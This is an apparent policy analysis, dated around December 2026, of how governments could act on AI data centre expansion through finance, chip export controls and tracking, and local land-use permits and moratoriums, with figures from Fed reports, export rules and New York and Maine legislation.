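In November the US Federal Reserve gave data centre debt its own section in its financial stability report for the first time. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout* (Lichtenberg, 2026) sets out the main figures. Seven technology companies had signed more than $1 trillion of leases that had not started, and had more than $2 trillion of guarantees and contracts that oblige them to pay. These are maximum amounts, and some of the guarantees may never cost anything. New debt for advanced computing had passed $680 billion by October, about five times the total for 2023. The largest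 American banks had close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology firms, developers, private lenders and utilities.

In a survey for the same report, 20 of 23 market participants named AI as a leading risk to the financial system, up from half in the spring. The Fed nevertheless described the banking system as sound and resilient, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026).

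Almost all of these warnings are about investors losing money. *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026) is a partial exception, because it also warns about frontier AI models themselves. Financial supervisors can therefore take an interest in dangerous AI, at least when it could harm the financial system.

### Six public levers

Governments can influence AI financing in at least six ways. In the United States, different bodies control them:

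| Lever | Who holds it | Purpose in law | Use so far on AI sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank supervision | Federal Reserve and other bank regulators | Sound banks, stable finance | Monitoring and stress tests; no known limit on data centre loans |
| Insurance supervision | State insurance regulators | Insurers that can pay claims | No known case |
| Securities disclosure | Securities and Exchange Commission | Informed investors, fair markets | General reporting rules |
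| Public loans and guarantees | Congress and federal departments | Set by each statute | Campaigners have proposed conditions |
| Tax breaks | State legislatures, local boards | Mostly economic development | Several states have cut them |
| Foreign-investment screening | A committee led by the Treasury; the president | National security | Little known use; one close precedent |

Bank supervisors can make data centre loans more expensive by requiring banks to hold more capital against them. However, the Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) lists the Fed's assigned objectives as full employment, stable prices, sound banks and efficient payments. A safety test for an AI model would be hard to justify on those grounds unless the model threatened the banks. American policy has also been moving towards lighter supervision. In June the Fed governor Michael Barr warned that this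 could produce a credit "sugar high" (Campbell, 2026, *Fed's Barr*).

Insurers hold some of the riskier debt, and their exposure to hyperscalers is growing, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Hyperscalers’ Shadow Borrowing Bolsters Private Credit Risks* (2026). A state regulator could ask them to hold more capital against that debt, but would have to justify this as protecting policyholders.

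Disclosure rules could help other authorities find a project, though they cannot stop it. Companies generally report leases and guarantees as totals, and a private bond sale like Hyperion's does not need public registration. The Securities and Exchange Commission could argue that investors need these details for each site. It could cite Barr's warning in November that hidden debts can make a market fall worse. If the rules also required the names of the main tenants, officials would know more about who was going to use each site.

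A government that lends money can set any conditions the law allows, much as it can when it offers federal land. The AI Now Institute's *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (2026), a guide for campaigners against the expansion, calls for public-benefit conditions on all federal investment in AI. Stargate would have given the government little opportunity to set such conditions because, although President Trump announced it from the White House, private investors were supposed to pay for it.

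China's government does far more through finance. State banks lend according to official plans, and provinces provide the land. Palladium reports that provinces and companies announced over 500 projects under a programme begun in 2022 but had finished only 150 by the end of 2024. Much of the new capacity stood idle. Beijing responded by setting minimum rates of use, banning small or locally funded sites, and requiring projects to line up buyers before construction. A state that controls lending can impose such rules early, but lending for political reasons created much of the waste.

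### Tax breaks and foreign investors

American states have used tax breaks more than any other financial lever. In *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, Bernard (2026) counted 47 data centre measures, none of them federal, that legislatures had enacted in their 2026 sessions by the end of July. Nine cut existing incentives and 16 imposed new regulation. Only two increased incentives, and both dated from April 2025.

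Tax exemptions for data centres cost Texas over $1 billion in revenue in 2025 and Virginia over $700 million in 2024, according to figures from the research group Good Jobs First that the AI Now Institute cites. These sums are large for a state but matter less to a developer. At a sales tax of 6 percent, an exemption on $30 billion of hardware saves $1.8 billion, or about 4 percent of the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculated that a year's delay at a 100-megawatt site costs $550 million. If that loss grows in proportion to size, a four-month delay at a one-gigawatt site would cost the developer about as much as the exemption saves. A company in a hurry might therefore give up the tax break rather than accept a slow negotiation over it.

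A legislature doesn't have the narrow mandate of a bank supervisor, so it could make a tax break depend on safety tests of AI models. State legislators have shown little interest in this. Bernard found that state bills almost never mentioned worries about AI itself, although those worries motivate some of the activists. He also doubts that smaller tax breaks will slow construction much.

Foreign-investment screening has the mandate closest to AI risk, since national security could include the control of advanced chips. It can also undo a purchase after the fact. In May 2024 President Biden ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell a cryptocurrency mine within a mile of a nuclear missile base in Wyoming, two years after the company had bought the land. But the American screening committee reviews stakes that give foreigners control or certain other rights, and an ordinary loan from abroad usually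 falls outside its remit. It also has no authority over a campus financed entirely with American money.

### Does acting on money work best?

The main argument for acting at this stage is that investors pay in instalments, and a lender can ask for new conditions each time. Abilene's second phase, for example, needed a new loan. Developers also need a lot of outside money. Morgan Stanley, cited by Palladium, estimated that hyperscalers could pay for only about half of the $2.9 trillion the world would spend on data centres through 2028. If the law required lenders to check for permits or safety plans before each payment, the lenders would do much of the enforcement, and a developer could not just wait for officials to lose interest.

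Cash-rich companies are the biggest obstacle to acting at this stage. Hyperscalers can start projects with their own money and bring in investors later, as Meta did. If they could no longer borrow, they would have to slow down but not stop. A study by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found that investment by data centre builders was close to their operating cash flow, according to EconoTimes' *Data center builders rely more on debt, St. Louis Fed paper says* (2026), which suggests they could still pay for most of their projects themselves.

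A lending rule would therefore have more effect on companies that depend on outside funding, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, data-centre developers like Crusoe and specialist computing companies like CoreWeave. Google and Meta, which also train frontier models, could carry on for longer. A rule that slows some leading AI developers and helps their richest competitors is of doubtful value to someone who wants to limit dangerous AI.

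Borrowers can also switch lenders. If American banks had to hold more capital against data centre loans, private-credit funds, insurers or foreign investors could take over some of the lending. Economists use "leakage" to mean the share of a restricted activity that moves to another place, supplier or method. Many of the lenders in the deals above are already outside the banking system, so a rule that covered only banks would have high leakage. It could still protect the banks, which is bank supervisors' job.

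Rules for later stages may affect lending more than rules about lending. In July 2026 American lawmakers proposed letting the government shut down the most powerful models. Chicago Booth notes that such regulation could reduce expected demand for computing, on which the loans depend. Lenders who take the proposal seriously will ask for higher interest rates or shorter loans before it becomes law. But the effect is hard to control, because lenders would charge careful developers more as well as careless ones.

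### If AI companies need a rescue

Governments could gain much more influence over AI companies if they ran out of money and asked for public help. When the US government rescued the insurer AIG and the car maker General Motors in 2008 and 2009, it took most of the shares in both and limited executives' pay. In return for a rescue, it could ask an AI company for safety tests, inspections or a say over how the company uses its chips.

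The dispute over such a rescue began in November 2025, before any company needed one, when OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, raised the idea of a federal guarantee for the borrowing that finances its chips. She then said that the company was not seeking a guarantee. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time, replied that there would be no federal bailout for AI. The AI Now Institute also wants Congress to reject a bailout. One reason to rule it out early is that lenders will lend more freely if they expect taxpayers to cover their losses, which would speed up the expansion that a government might later want to control.

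Analysts disagree about whether there will be a crisis to respond to. In the stress test that Chicago Booth describes, AI-related shares lose $10 trillion to $14 trillion, but lenders lose only $60 billion to $140 billion. The first losses fall mostly on private-credit funds, and through them on pension plans and endowments. Because these funds rely less on short-term borrowing than banks did in 2008, Hepp expects the losses to appear gradually, as failed refinancings and delayed projects. Governments would then have no obvious moment to step in.

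Palladium sees more resemblance to 2008, because many deals that look separate depend on the same few companies. Large technology companies make up about a third of the S&P 500, so ordinary pension savers are exposed too. Hepp's case about the lenders is more detailed, but his own figure for shares is large enough to create political pressure for help even if the banks are safe.

A government that wants to attach conditions to a rescue would need to have them ready, since rescues often take place over a few days. The companies would already have built their data centres, so a rescue would be a better time to set rules for the use of existing chips than to decide where new sites should go.

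## Acting when chips are ordered, made and shipped

A rule about chips could reach cash-rich companies that a lending rule would miss. Google and Meta, for example, can build a data centre without a lender but still need chips to run models in it. A chip rule could also affect a project at a late stage, because the chips are usually the last thing to arrive. But chip makers commit money and factory space long before a data centre receives anything, and the stock of chips that a rule may not cover grows every month while the government is writing it.

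### From reservation to rack

Nvidia designs chips but owns no chip factories, so it reserves capacity at other companies. TSMC makes the processors on silicon wafers. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor. A packaging plant, often TSMC's own, then mounts processor and memory side by side on a shared base. A shortage of processors, memory or packaging delays the finished chip, so Nvidia has to reserve all three, often before it knows exactly who will buy the chips.

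Buyers receive allocations, which are shares of the coming output. Other manufacturers build the chips into servers and racks, test them and ship them to the site. Each step has its own commitment point:

| Step | Last moment to redirect it cheaply | What remains possible afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reserving capacity | Before the designer signs the supply contract | Using the capacity for another chip, or paying to leave it idle |
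| Making the processor | Before work on the wafer starts | Selling the same chip to a different customer |
| Packaging | Before the plant mounts the memory | Slowing the chip or switching off parts of it |
| Allocation and assembly | Before delivery of the servers | Resale, perhaps with some rewiring |
| Shipment abroad | Before departure | Conditions on how the owner uses the chips |

Redirecting a chip costs little if another customer wants it. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with American limits on chip sales to China. When the US government began requiring licences for it in April 2025, few other customers wanted such a slow chip. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and purchase obligations it could not recover, according to *Wiki/Primary documents*, a personal wiki that quotes the company's filings. TSMC reassigned the H20's production lines to other products. After the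 government relented that summer, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that making H20s from scratch could take nine months.

Refusing a licence for Nvidia's main products mostly changes who gets the chips. That suits national security officials but does little for someone who wants to limit dangerous AI everywhere, because the same chips will soon run in another data centre. To reduce the total number of chips, a government would have to limit how many the factories make, and no government has tried this.

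### Orders that run years ahead

Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (secwatch.observer, 2026), a summary of the company's November filing. They were $50.3 billion a year earlier, when Nvidia said it was ordering "to secure long lead-time components", in a statement that Boardroom Alpha reproduces. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers now total $540 billion, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026).

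Nvidia's production costs give an idea of how far ahead these orders reach. Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion and a gross margin of about 75 percent, so the goods it sold cost about $29 billion. At that rate, $390 billion would pay for more than three years of production. If costs keep growing by 20 percent a quarter, as revenue just did, the same sum would last a little over a year and a half. This is only a rough guide, since Nvidia can probably change or delay some of the orders. Still, production of many of the chips that will reach data centres by the middle of 2028 may already be planned.

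Memory makers are in a similar position. The market researcher IDC says supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take up about half of available memory capacity, as Android Authority reported in December 2026. IDC expects the average smartphone to cost about 29 percent more in 2026 as a result, and shipments of phones and PCs to fall by about 14 percent.

During the memory shortage, phone and computer makers would take any capacity that AI companies gave up, so memory makers would lose less from a limit on AI orders than Nvidia would. But a government cannot count on a shortage to hold AI back, because AI companies can outbid the makers of cheap phones. A new factory would take several years to ease the shortage.

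Officials can follow these commitments in quarterly filings, which gives them more than a year's notice of how many chips are coming, but not of where the chips will go.

### The law in December 2026

American export law reaches chips that never touch American soil. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made in Taiwan falls under US controls if its makers used certain American technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security grants or refuses the licences. As of 9 December 2026, these were the main rules for advanced AI chips:

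| Who receives or uses the chips | Rule |
|---|---|
| Buyers in China | Licence; officials consider Nvidia's H200 case by case |
| Chinese companies that use chips abroad | Licence above a threshold |
| Buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Licence, with an exemption for American-owned companies if the seller reports the transaction |
| The UAE's government and approved companies there | No licence |
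| Buyers in Saudi Arabia and several other Gulf states | Licence |
| Buyers in the United States | No licence |

The second and third rows are new and come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November. Before it, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could often rent the same chip in Malaysia. Now anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers chips needs a licence if they know a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt.

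Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Abilene had more than a hundred times as many chips, of a newer type, by December 2025. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a cluster among linked buildings. A Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts at many separate sites, which would be enough to run models but awkward for training a large one.

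The rule also applies after delivery. A data centre that bought its chips for local customers needs a licence if it later starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". An export-control agency can therefore influence how chips already in use are used, although it depends on operators to check who their customers are and who owns those customers. Morrison Foerster calls some of the government's statements about the legality of earlier deployments contestable, so operators may challenge them.

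Factories must also check. They must presume that an advanced processor is a controlled data centre chip unless they can show otherwise, for example because the US government has approved its designer. The November rule left designers from restricted countries fewer ways to overcome this presumption. This is the earliest point in the chain where export law applies, because a factory that cannot clear its customer has reason to refuse the order before production starts.

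Congress may soon add more controls. The House's final version of the annual defence bill includes three export-control bills, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. The Match Act concerns chipmaking machines such as ASML's. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to include a way to check whether someone has diverted them.

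These bills will probably become law, though Congress had not passed them by 9 December. Faisal (2026) points out in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. But in 2025 Nvidia and the White House got a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from the defence bill. It would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones when chips were scarce.

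Permission to export does not guarantee a sale either. In its forecast for the quarter ending in January 2027, Nvidia assumes no revenue from data centre processors in China, even though American officials can approve H200 exports. Chinese regulators have at times told domestic companies to avoid Nvidia's chips.

### Conditions on chips for the Gulf

Export licences let the United States set conditions on whole data centres in the Gulf states. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 Blackwell-generation chips each for G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, and Humain, a Saudi company. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements. A large campus takes a year or more to fill with chips, so a government that licenses each delivery can check whether the owner kept its promises before approving the next one.

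The United States gave up most of this influence over the UAE in July 2026, when it moved the country into a group of trusted partners that had included no Arab state (Ata, *Major US boost for UAE*). *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) lists G42, its subsidiary Core42, Amazon, Apple and xAI among the companies that no longer need licences there. The state-backed investor MGX still needs them, but the Commerce Department promised to "favorably review" its applications, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026).

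The Commerce Department justified the change by citing the UAE's help against Iran, its trade with the United States and its investments there. These reasons have little to do with how anyone will use the chips. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) finds it unclear what the United States got in return.

A supporter could answer that a licence regime only works while the buyer has no good alternative, and that it is better for the UAE to depend on American chips than on Huawei's. The November rule also kept part of the old protection, because its limit on serving Chinese companies applies worldwide. But officials no longer see each shipment before it leaves, so they have to find out about violations afterwards. The United States can still threaten to withdraw the privilege, but withdrawing it would be a severe step to take against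 an ally over a single data centre.

This loss matters more because projects in the UAE can be built quickly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that, if war in the region does not delay it, a UAE project takes about 22 months from approval to its first running chips, compared with 24 in the United States. Without a licence requirement, UAE projects have one less source of delay.

### What happened after October 2022

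The United States first restricted China's access to advanced AI chips on 7 October 2022. The years since then are the best evidence of how long a chip rule takes to work, and most of the delay came from the routes it left open:

| Route | How long it stayed open |
|---|---|
| A800 and H800, Nvidia chips with slower connections | About 12 months, until October 2023 |
| H20, a chip with less processing power | About 18 months, until April 2025, and again later |
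| Large-scale use of chips in other countries | About 49 months, until November 2026 |

The first rule applied only to chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Within about a month, Nvidia announced the A800, which calculated as fast as the restricted A100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. The government then dropped connection speed from the test, and Nvidia responded with the H20, which calculated more slowly but had fast memory and ran trained models well. Nvidia could adapt a product in months, but the government took a year or more to change the rule.

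In August 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that the Chinese companies Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had also ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips because they feared new restrictions. Only $1 billion of the chips were due for delivery by the end of the year. The next rule came in October, before the rest were due, which shows that an order gives a buyer little protection until the chips have crossed the border.

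The government has since given less notice. It filed the November 2026 rule for publication three days before the rule took effect and asked for comments afterwards. Chips already in transit could still arrive under the old rules within 30 days, on certain conditions. The Chip Security Act, by contrast, has been before Congress since May 2025, so buyers have had a year and a half to stock up on chips without the mechanism it would require.

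Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand reached China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle figure. That range is too wide to be much use in judging whether enforcement works. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, says diversion indisputably happens but its exact volume remains unknown. US prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought from Nvidia, helped smuggle Nvidia's products to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

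The effect of chip export controls on Chinese AI took years to appear. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its V3 model in December 2024, more than two years after the first controls. It trained the model on 2,048 H800s, a chip that was legal to sell to China until October 2023. DeepSeek's founder had complained earlier in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money, so the controls were already holding the company back, though outsiders could hardly have seen this from its models.

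By November 2026 the gap was easier to see. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which runs on Huawei's own chips, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. This compares only two sites, so it leaves out any capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad or build with smuggled chips. It also doesn't show how much of the gap is due to the chip controls rather than to the limits on chipmaking machines and memory or to Huawei's own difficulties.

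Even a perfect rule would have taken effect with some delay, because an export ban does not take away chips that a country already has. Suppose a country's stock stopped growing on the day of the ban while everyone else's doubled every nine months. Its stock would be 40 percent of what it would have had by keeping pace after one year, 16 percent after two, and about 6 percent after three. A government that wants to restrain a rival within a year can therefore expect only part of the effect, and would have to act before the need is obvious.

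### Finding out where chips are

To enforce any of these rules, an agency has to know who bought the chips, and the simplest way to find out is to require sellers to report large purchases. There are few sellers, and more than half of Nvidia's data centre revenue comes from hyperscalers, so the paperwork would be light. Sastry and colleagues proposed an international registry of AI chips in 2024. The November rule requires reports on exempt sales in the five added countries, but the United States has had no general requirement to report large domestic clusters since President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order.

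Sales records go out of date when somebody resells the chips, a problem that location verification is meant to solve. In the version that CSET considers most robust, landmark servers at known places send a message to the chip and time its reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply in 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. A chip in Guangzhou, about 2,500 kilometres away, would need at least 25 milliseconds to reply.

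A smuggler can delay the chip's reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. To make the chip seem closer, he would have to extract the secret key it uses to sign its replies and have a closer device reply instead. He could also disconnect the chip. A chip that doesn't reply may be broken or in storage, so CSET recommends physical inspections of suspicious cases.

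CSET concludes that such a system would have a "feasible but non-trivial cost", and that it would produce leads and make smuggling more expensive. It also warns that the method has serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. CSET wants one body to keep track of where every chip should be, even after resale, and an independent operator to run the servers. A location check also would not detect a Chinese company renting a chip that has never left Malaysia.

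The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, who helped sponsor the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia staff told him privately that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Since CSET also considers the method workable, cost and usefulness seem to be more serious objections than feasibility.

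The bill leaves much of the choice of mechanism to the Commerce Department. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the department up to a year after enactment to require one, which could be software, hardware or periodic inspections. Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal training, objects that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can return the chips before they arrive. She is right that surprise visits would be harder to evade. If the department chose only periodic inspections, the law could take effect quickly but achieve little.

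### Limits built into chips

Designers could go further and make chips that restrict their own use. A chip could stop working unless its owner regularly renewed a digital licence, or it could be built to connect to only a limited number of others, which would allow small jobs but prevent large training runs. Such limits would be more useful against dangerous AI than location checks, because they would still work after the chip had changed hands. They would also let a government act on a data centre years after it could have blocked the shipment of chips.

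Chips that need a licence to run carry risks. Anyone who stole the keys that issue licences could switch off data centres across the world, and foreign buyers might not want to depend on the US government's permission. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected tracking and shutdown functions in the H20 chip. Nvidia replied that its chips had no such functions and should not have any. If buyers turned to Huawei for this reason, the United States could lose some of the influence it already has.

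A limit built into hardware also takes longer to introduce than one in software. Engineers have to design it, test it against attackers and include it in a new generation of chips. The designer may already have placed the factory and memory orders for that generation.

### How fast a new requirement spreads

Suppose that a government requires some new feature in all AI chips, and that the first compliant ones ship d months later. Until then, every new chip is an old-style chip. From month d onwards the old stock stops growing, while the installed base (all the chips in operation) keeps doubling every T months. If nobody retires any chips, the compliant share of total compute in month t is:

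1 − 2^(−(t−d)/T)

Epoch AI's sales figures suggest a value for T. Growth by a factor of about 2.5 a year means that the computing capacity of the chips sold doubles every nine months. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the installed base will come to grow at the same rate. The records for single sites, which double every seven months in compute and every ten in power, are less suitable because they follow only the largest sites, but they give a reasonable range. The last row of the table shows what would happen if growth slowed to half its present pace:

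| Doubling time (T) | 6 months after first shipment | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 45% | 70% | 91% | 97% |
| 9 months | 37% | 60% | 84% | 94% |
| 10 months | 34% | 56% | 81% | 92% |
| 18 months | 21% | 37% | 60% | 75% |

If T is nine months and a hardware feature takes 24 months to reach the market, 60 percent of compute complies by month 36. With a software mechanism that is ready after 12 months, 84 percent complies by the same date.

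When chip production grows fast, chips that meet a new requirement soon outnumber older ones. A policy that slowed production would also slow the spread of safer chips, so a government that wants both slower production and safer chips should require the safety feature first.

Buyers can lower the compliant share by stocking up on chips without the feature. If they bring forward three months' worth of purchases, the effect is about the same as if compliant chips had shipped three months later, and the share in month 36 falls from 60 to 50 percent. Retirements raise the share, since owners usually retire the oldest chips first.

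The Chip Security Act would cover much less than these percentages suggest because it applies only to chips sent abroad. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the American share of the world's high-performance AI compute at about 75 percent in 2025. If that share stays the same and chips with the mechanism begin shipping a year after the law is enacted, about 84 percent of the remaining quarter, or roughly a fifth of the world's compute, would have it by month 36. The share would be smaller if China makes more of its own chips.

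### What the old chips can still do

The percentages don't measure how many old chips there are. With T at nine months, the installed base grows more than sixfold in the 24 months before the first compliant chip ships, and all of that growth is in old-style chips. When the requirement covers 60 percent of compute, the other 40 percent is still more than six times the world's total compute on the day the government adopted the rule. Someone who gathered 5 percent of the old chips would have about a third of that day's total.

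Leading developers would probably switch to compliant chips sooner than the average owner. New chips do more work per watt, and a company that has waited years for a grid connection will not want to waste power on old ones. A feature meant to control the largest training runs could therefore cover most of them within a year or so of first shipment, if developers did not stockpile old chips. Developers could still gather old chips for a big run, but it would use more electricity.

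Smaller users could keep old chips for much longer. A few thousand chips are enough to train a capable model, as DeepSeek showed, and running one takes far fewer. As large companies replace their hardware, they will sell some of their old chips, perhaps to buyers in places with cheap power and little supervision.

Software can bring some old chips under a new rule. Nvidia could include a location check in an update and refuse support to owners who don't install it. This would work for companies that depend on that support, but smugglers would avoid the update. A government could also pay owners to destroy old chips or hand them in, though this would be expensive while those chips still earn good money. A registry would cost much less. Sellers still know where they delivered most of the chips in use today, but each resale makes those records less reliable, so it makes sense to require reporting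 before new hardware.

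## Permits for land, buildings and emissions

A planning commission can stop a data centre with one vote, whereas a chip rule takes years to affect the installed base. In the United States, states, counties and towns hold most of these votes. Data centres typically need no federal permit, according to *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy* (Hunter, 2026). The main exceptions are sites on federal land and sites where the developer has to fill wetlands. The law that President Trump signed on 3 December to speed up federal permitting therefore leaves most decisions with state and local governments.

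### Who decides, and on what grounds

A large site usually needs most of these approvals. The times are rough, and a disputed case can take much longer:

| Approval | Who decides | Grounds | Usual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rezoning | City council or county board | Fit with the local land-use plan | 3–12 months |
| Special-use permit | Planning commission or zoning board | Standards in the local ordinance, such as noise and traffic | 2–6 months |
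| Building permit | Building department | Structural, fire and electrical codes | Weeks to a few months |
| Air permit | State or local air agency | Emission limits | Weeks for a small source, a year or more for a major one |
| Water permits | State agency; Army Corps of Engineers for wetlands | Effects of withdrawals and discharges | Weeks for routine cases, a year or more for others |
| Environmental review | An agency that has to approve the project | Whether it has studied the effects properly | Months to years |

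A zoning ordinance divides a town or county into districts and lists what owners may build in each. Where the list includes data centres, a developer can build one "by right", which means officials check the plans but do not vote on whether they want the project. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, allowed this in several districts until March 2025.

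Where the zoning ordinance does not list data centres as a permitted use, the developer needs a rezoning or a special-use permit. Elected officials have wide discretion over a rezoning because it changes the local law. Discretion over a special-use permit is narrower, because a board that refuses one generally has to show with evidence that the project fails a standard in the ordinance. Building inspectors have the least discretion and must approve plans that meet building codes.

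State and local agencies issue air permits under the federal Clean Air Act. A developer can often avoid the slow procedure for major sources by accepting a cap on its generators' hours, which keeps the site's permitted emissions below the threshold. The long federal environmental reviews mentioned earlier apply only when a federal agency must approve or fund something. New York, California and some other states have similar laws for state and local decisions. The agency cannot issue its permit until the review is complete, so an unfinished review can block a project as effectively as a refusal, even though the review itself doesn't decide whether the project is acceptable.

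A refusal also has to withstand a legal challenge. In September 2025, Saline Township, Michigan, refused to rezone farmland for a data centre for Oracle and OpenAI. The developer and the landowners sued, arguing that Michigan law does not let a township exclude a lawful land use entirely. The township, which had little money for a long lawsuit, settled within weeks and let the project go ahead with some conditions. The data centre is now under construction.

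### When a developer gains a protected right to build

After a certain moment, a town that changes its zoning rules can no longer apply the new ones to a project. Lawyers call this vesting, and it comes at very different times:

| State | When the right to build usually vests |
|---|---|
| Texas | At the first permit application, for most local rules |
| Washington | At a complete application for a building permit |
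| Virginia | After an official approval of the specific project and substantial spending that relies on it |
| California | After substantial work under a building permit, or earlier by agreement with the local government |
| New York | After substantial construction and spending under a valid permit |

For zoning, the commitment point is vesting, when a developer gains the right to build under existing land-use rules. In Texas, this can happen before anyone outside the permit office knows about the project, while in New York a developer may hold a permit and still lose the right to use it. Identical moratoriums (temporary legal stops on new permits, construction or connections) adopted on the same day could therefore stop a project in Buffalo but not an equally advanced one in Dallas. Vesting mostly protects against new land-use rules, so an air regulator can usually still tighten emission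 limits later.

Legislators can also exempt, or "grandfather", more projects than the courts would require. The scope of these exemptions became one of the main disputes in both states whose moratorium bills reached the governor in 2026.

### Maine's veto and New York's order

In April 2026 Maine's legislature approved an 18-month pause on new data centres above 20 megawatts, during which a council would study their effects on electricity prices, the grid and the environment. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it after lawmakers declined to exempt one proposed project in the town of Jay (Data Center Watch, 2026, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*). Maine did end its tax incentives for data centres and set up an advisory council. The legislature would probably have lost very little by exempting Jay, since Maine has few large projects.

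New York's legislature passed its own bill quickly. Sponsors introduced the Responsible Data Center Development Act late on Monday, 1 June, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York Lawmakers on Track to Halt Data Center Construction* (2026). By Thursday it had passed the Senate by 44 votes to 16 and the Assembly by 102 to 39, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The bill then awaited a decision by Governor Kathy Hochul, who had said that municipalities should decide such matters, according to News From The States.

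On 14 July Hochul issued an executive order that made New York the first state with a statewide moratorium. The law firm DLA Piper's guide, *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), compares the order with the bill. The order requires the state's environmental department to stop work on applications for discretionary permits from data centres that use 50 megawatts or more. Applications already complete on 14 July can proceed. Sites used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care are exempt, as is Empire AI, the state's research computing consortium. The order does not affect permits from local governments.

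New York lawmakers had also introduced a much tougher bill, which DLA Piper's *New York Proposes Moratorium On Data Center Permits* describes. The four measures differ most in which projects they spare:

| Measure | Size covered | Length | What it stops | Projects spared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York order, July 2026 | 50 MW and above | Until a state review is finished | Discretionary state environmental permits | Those with complete applications |
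| New York bill, passed June 2026 | 20 MW and above | 1 year | All new approvals by the environmental department | Those already under construction |
| Earlier New York bill | 20 MW and above | At least 3 years | State and local permits | Only as far as existing permits allow |
| Maine bill, vetoed April 2026 | Above 20 MW | 18 months | New data centres | No exemption for the project in Jay |

Suppose a developer broke ground in May 2026 on a 100-megawatt site but had not finished its application for an air permit. The order blocks that permit, while the June bill would allow it. If a neighbouring developer had completed its application but not started construction, the order would allow its permit and the bill would block it. The bill also gives developers a reason to start construction before it takes effect, and they have had six months to do so. Developers could not rush to beat the governor's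 cut-off, because it fell on the day she issued the order.

The bill's other provisions would apply to many existing sites. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, every data centre with a peak load of 5 megawatts or more would have to get a third of its electricity from renewable sources starting in 2030, rising to two-thirds in 2035 and 90 percent in 2040. Existing operators would have two years to meet new efficiency goals. Burns (2026) adds in *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation* that the bill might also affect sites whose cooling uses a lot of water. A legislature can therefore exempt existing buildings from some new rules and still regulate how they are run.

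### How long New York's pause will last

The governor's office announced a pause of up to one year, but the law firm Phillips Lytle (2026) points out that the order contains no such limit. The pause lasts until the Department of Public Service, which oversees utilities, completes a statewide environmental review. The department must publish a scope for the review, take comments, hold a hearing and write a final statement with findings. Until then, nobody can carry out a separate state environmental review for an individual data centre, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026).

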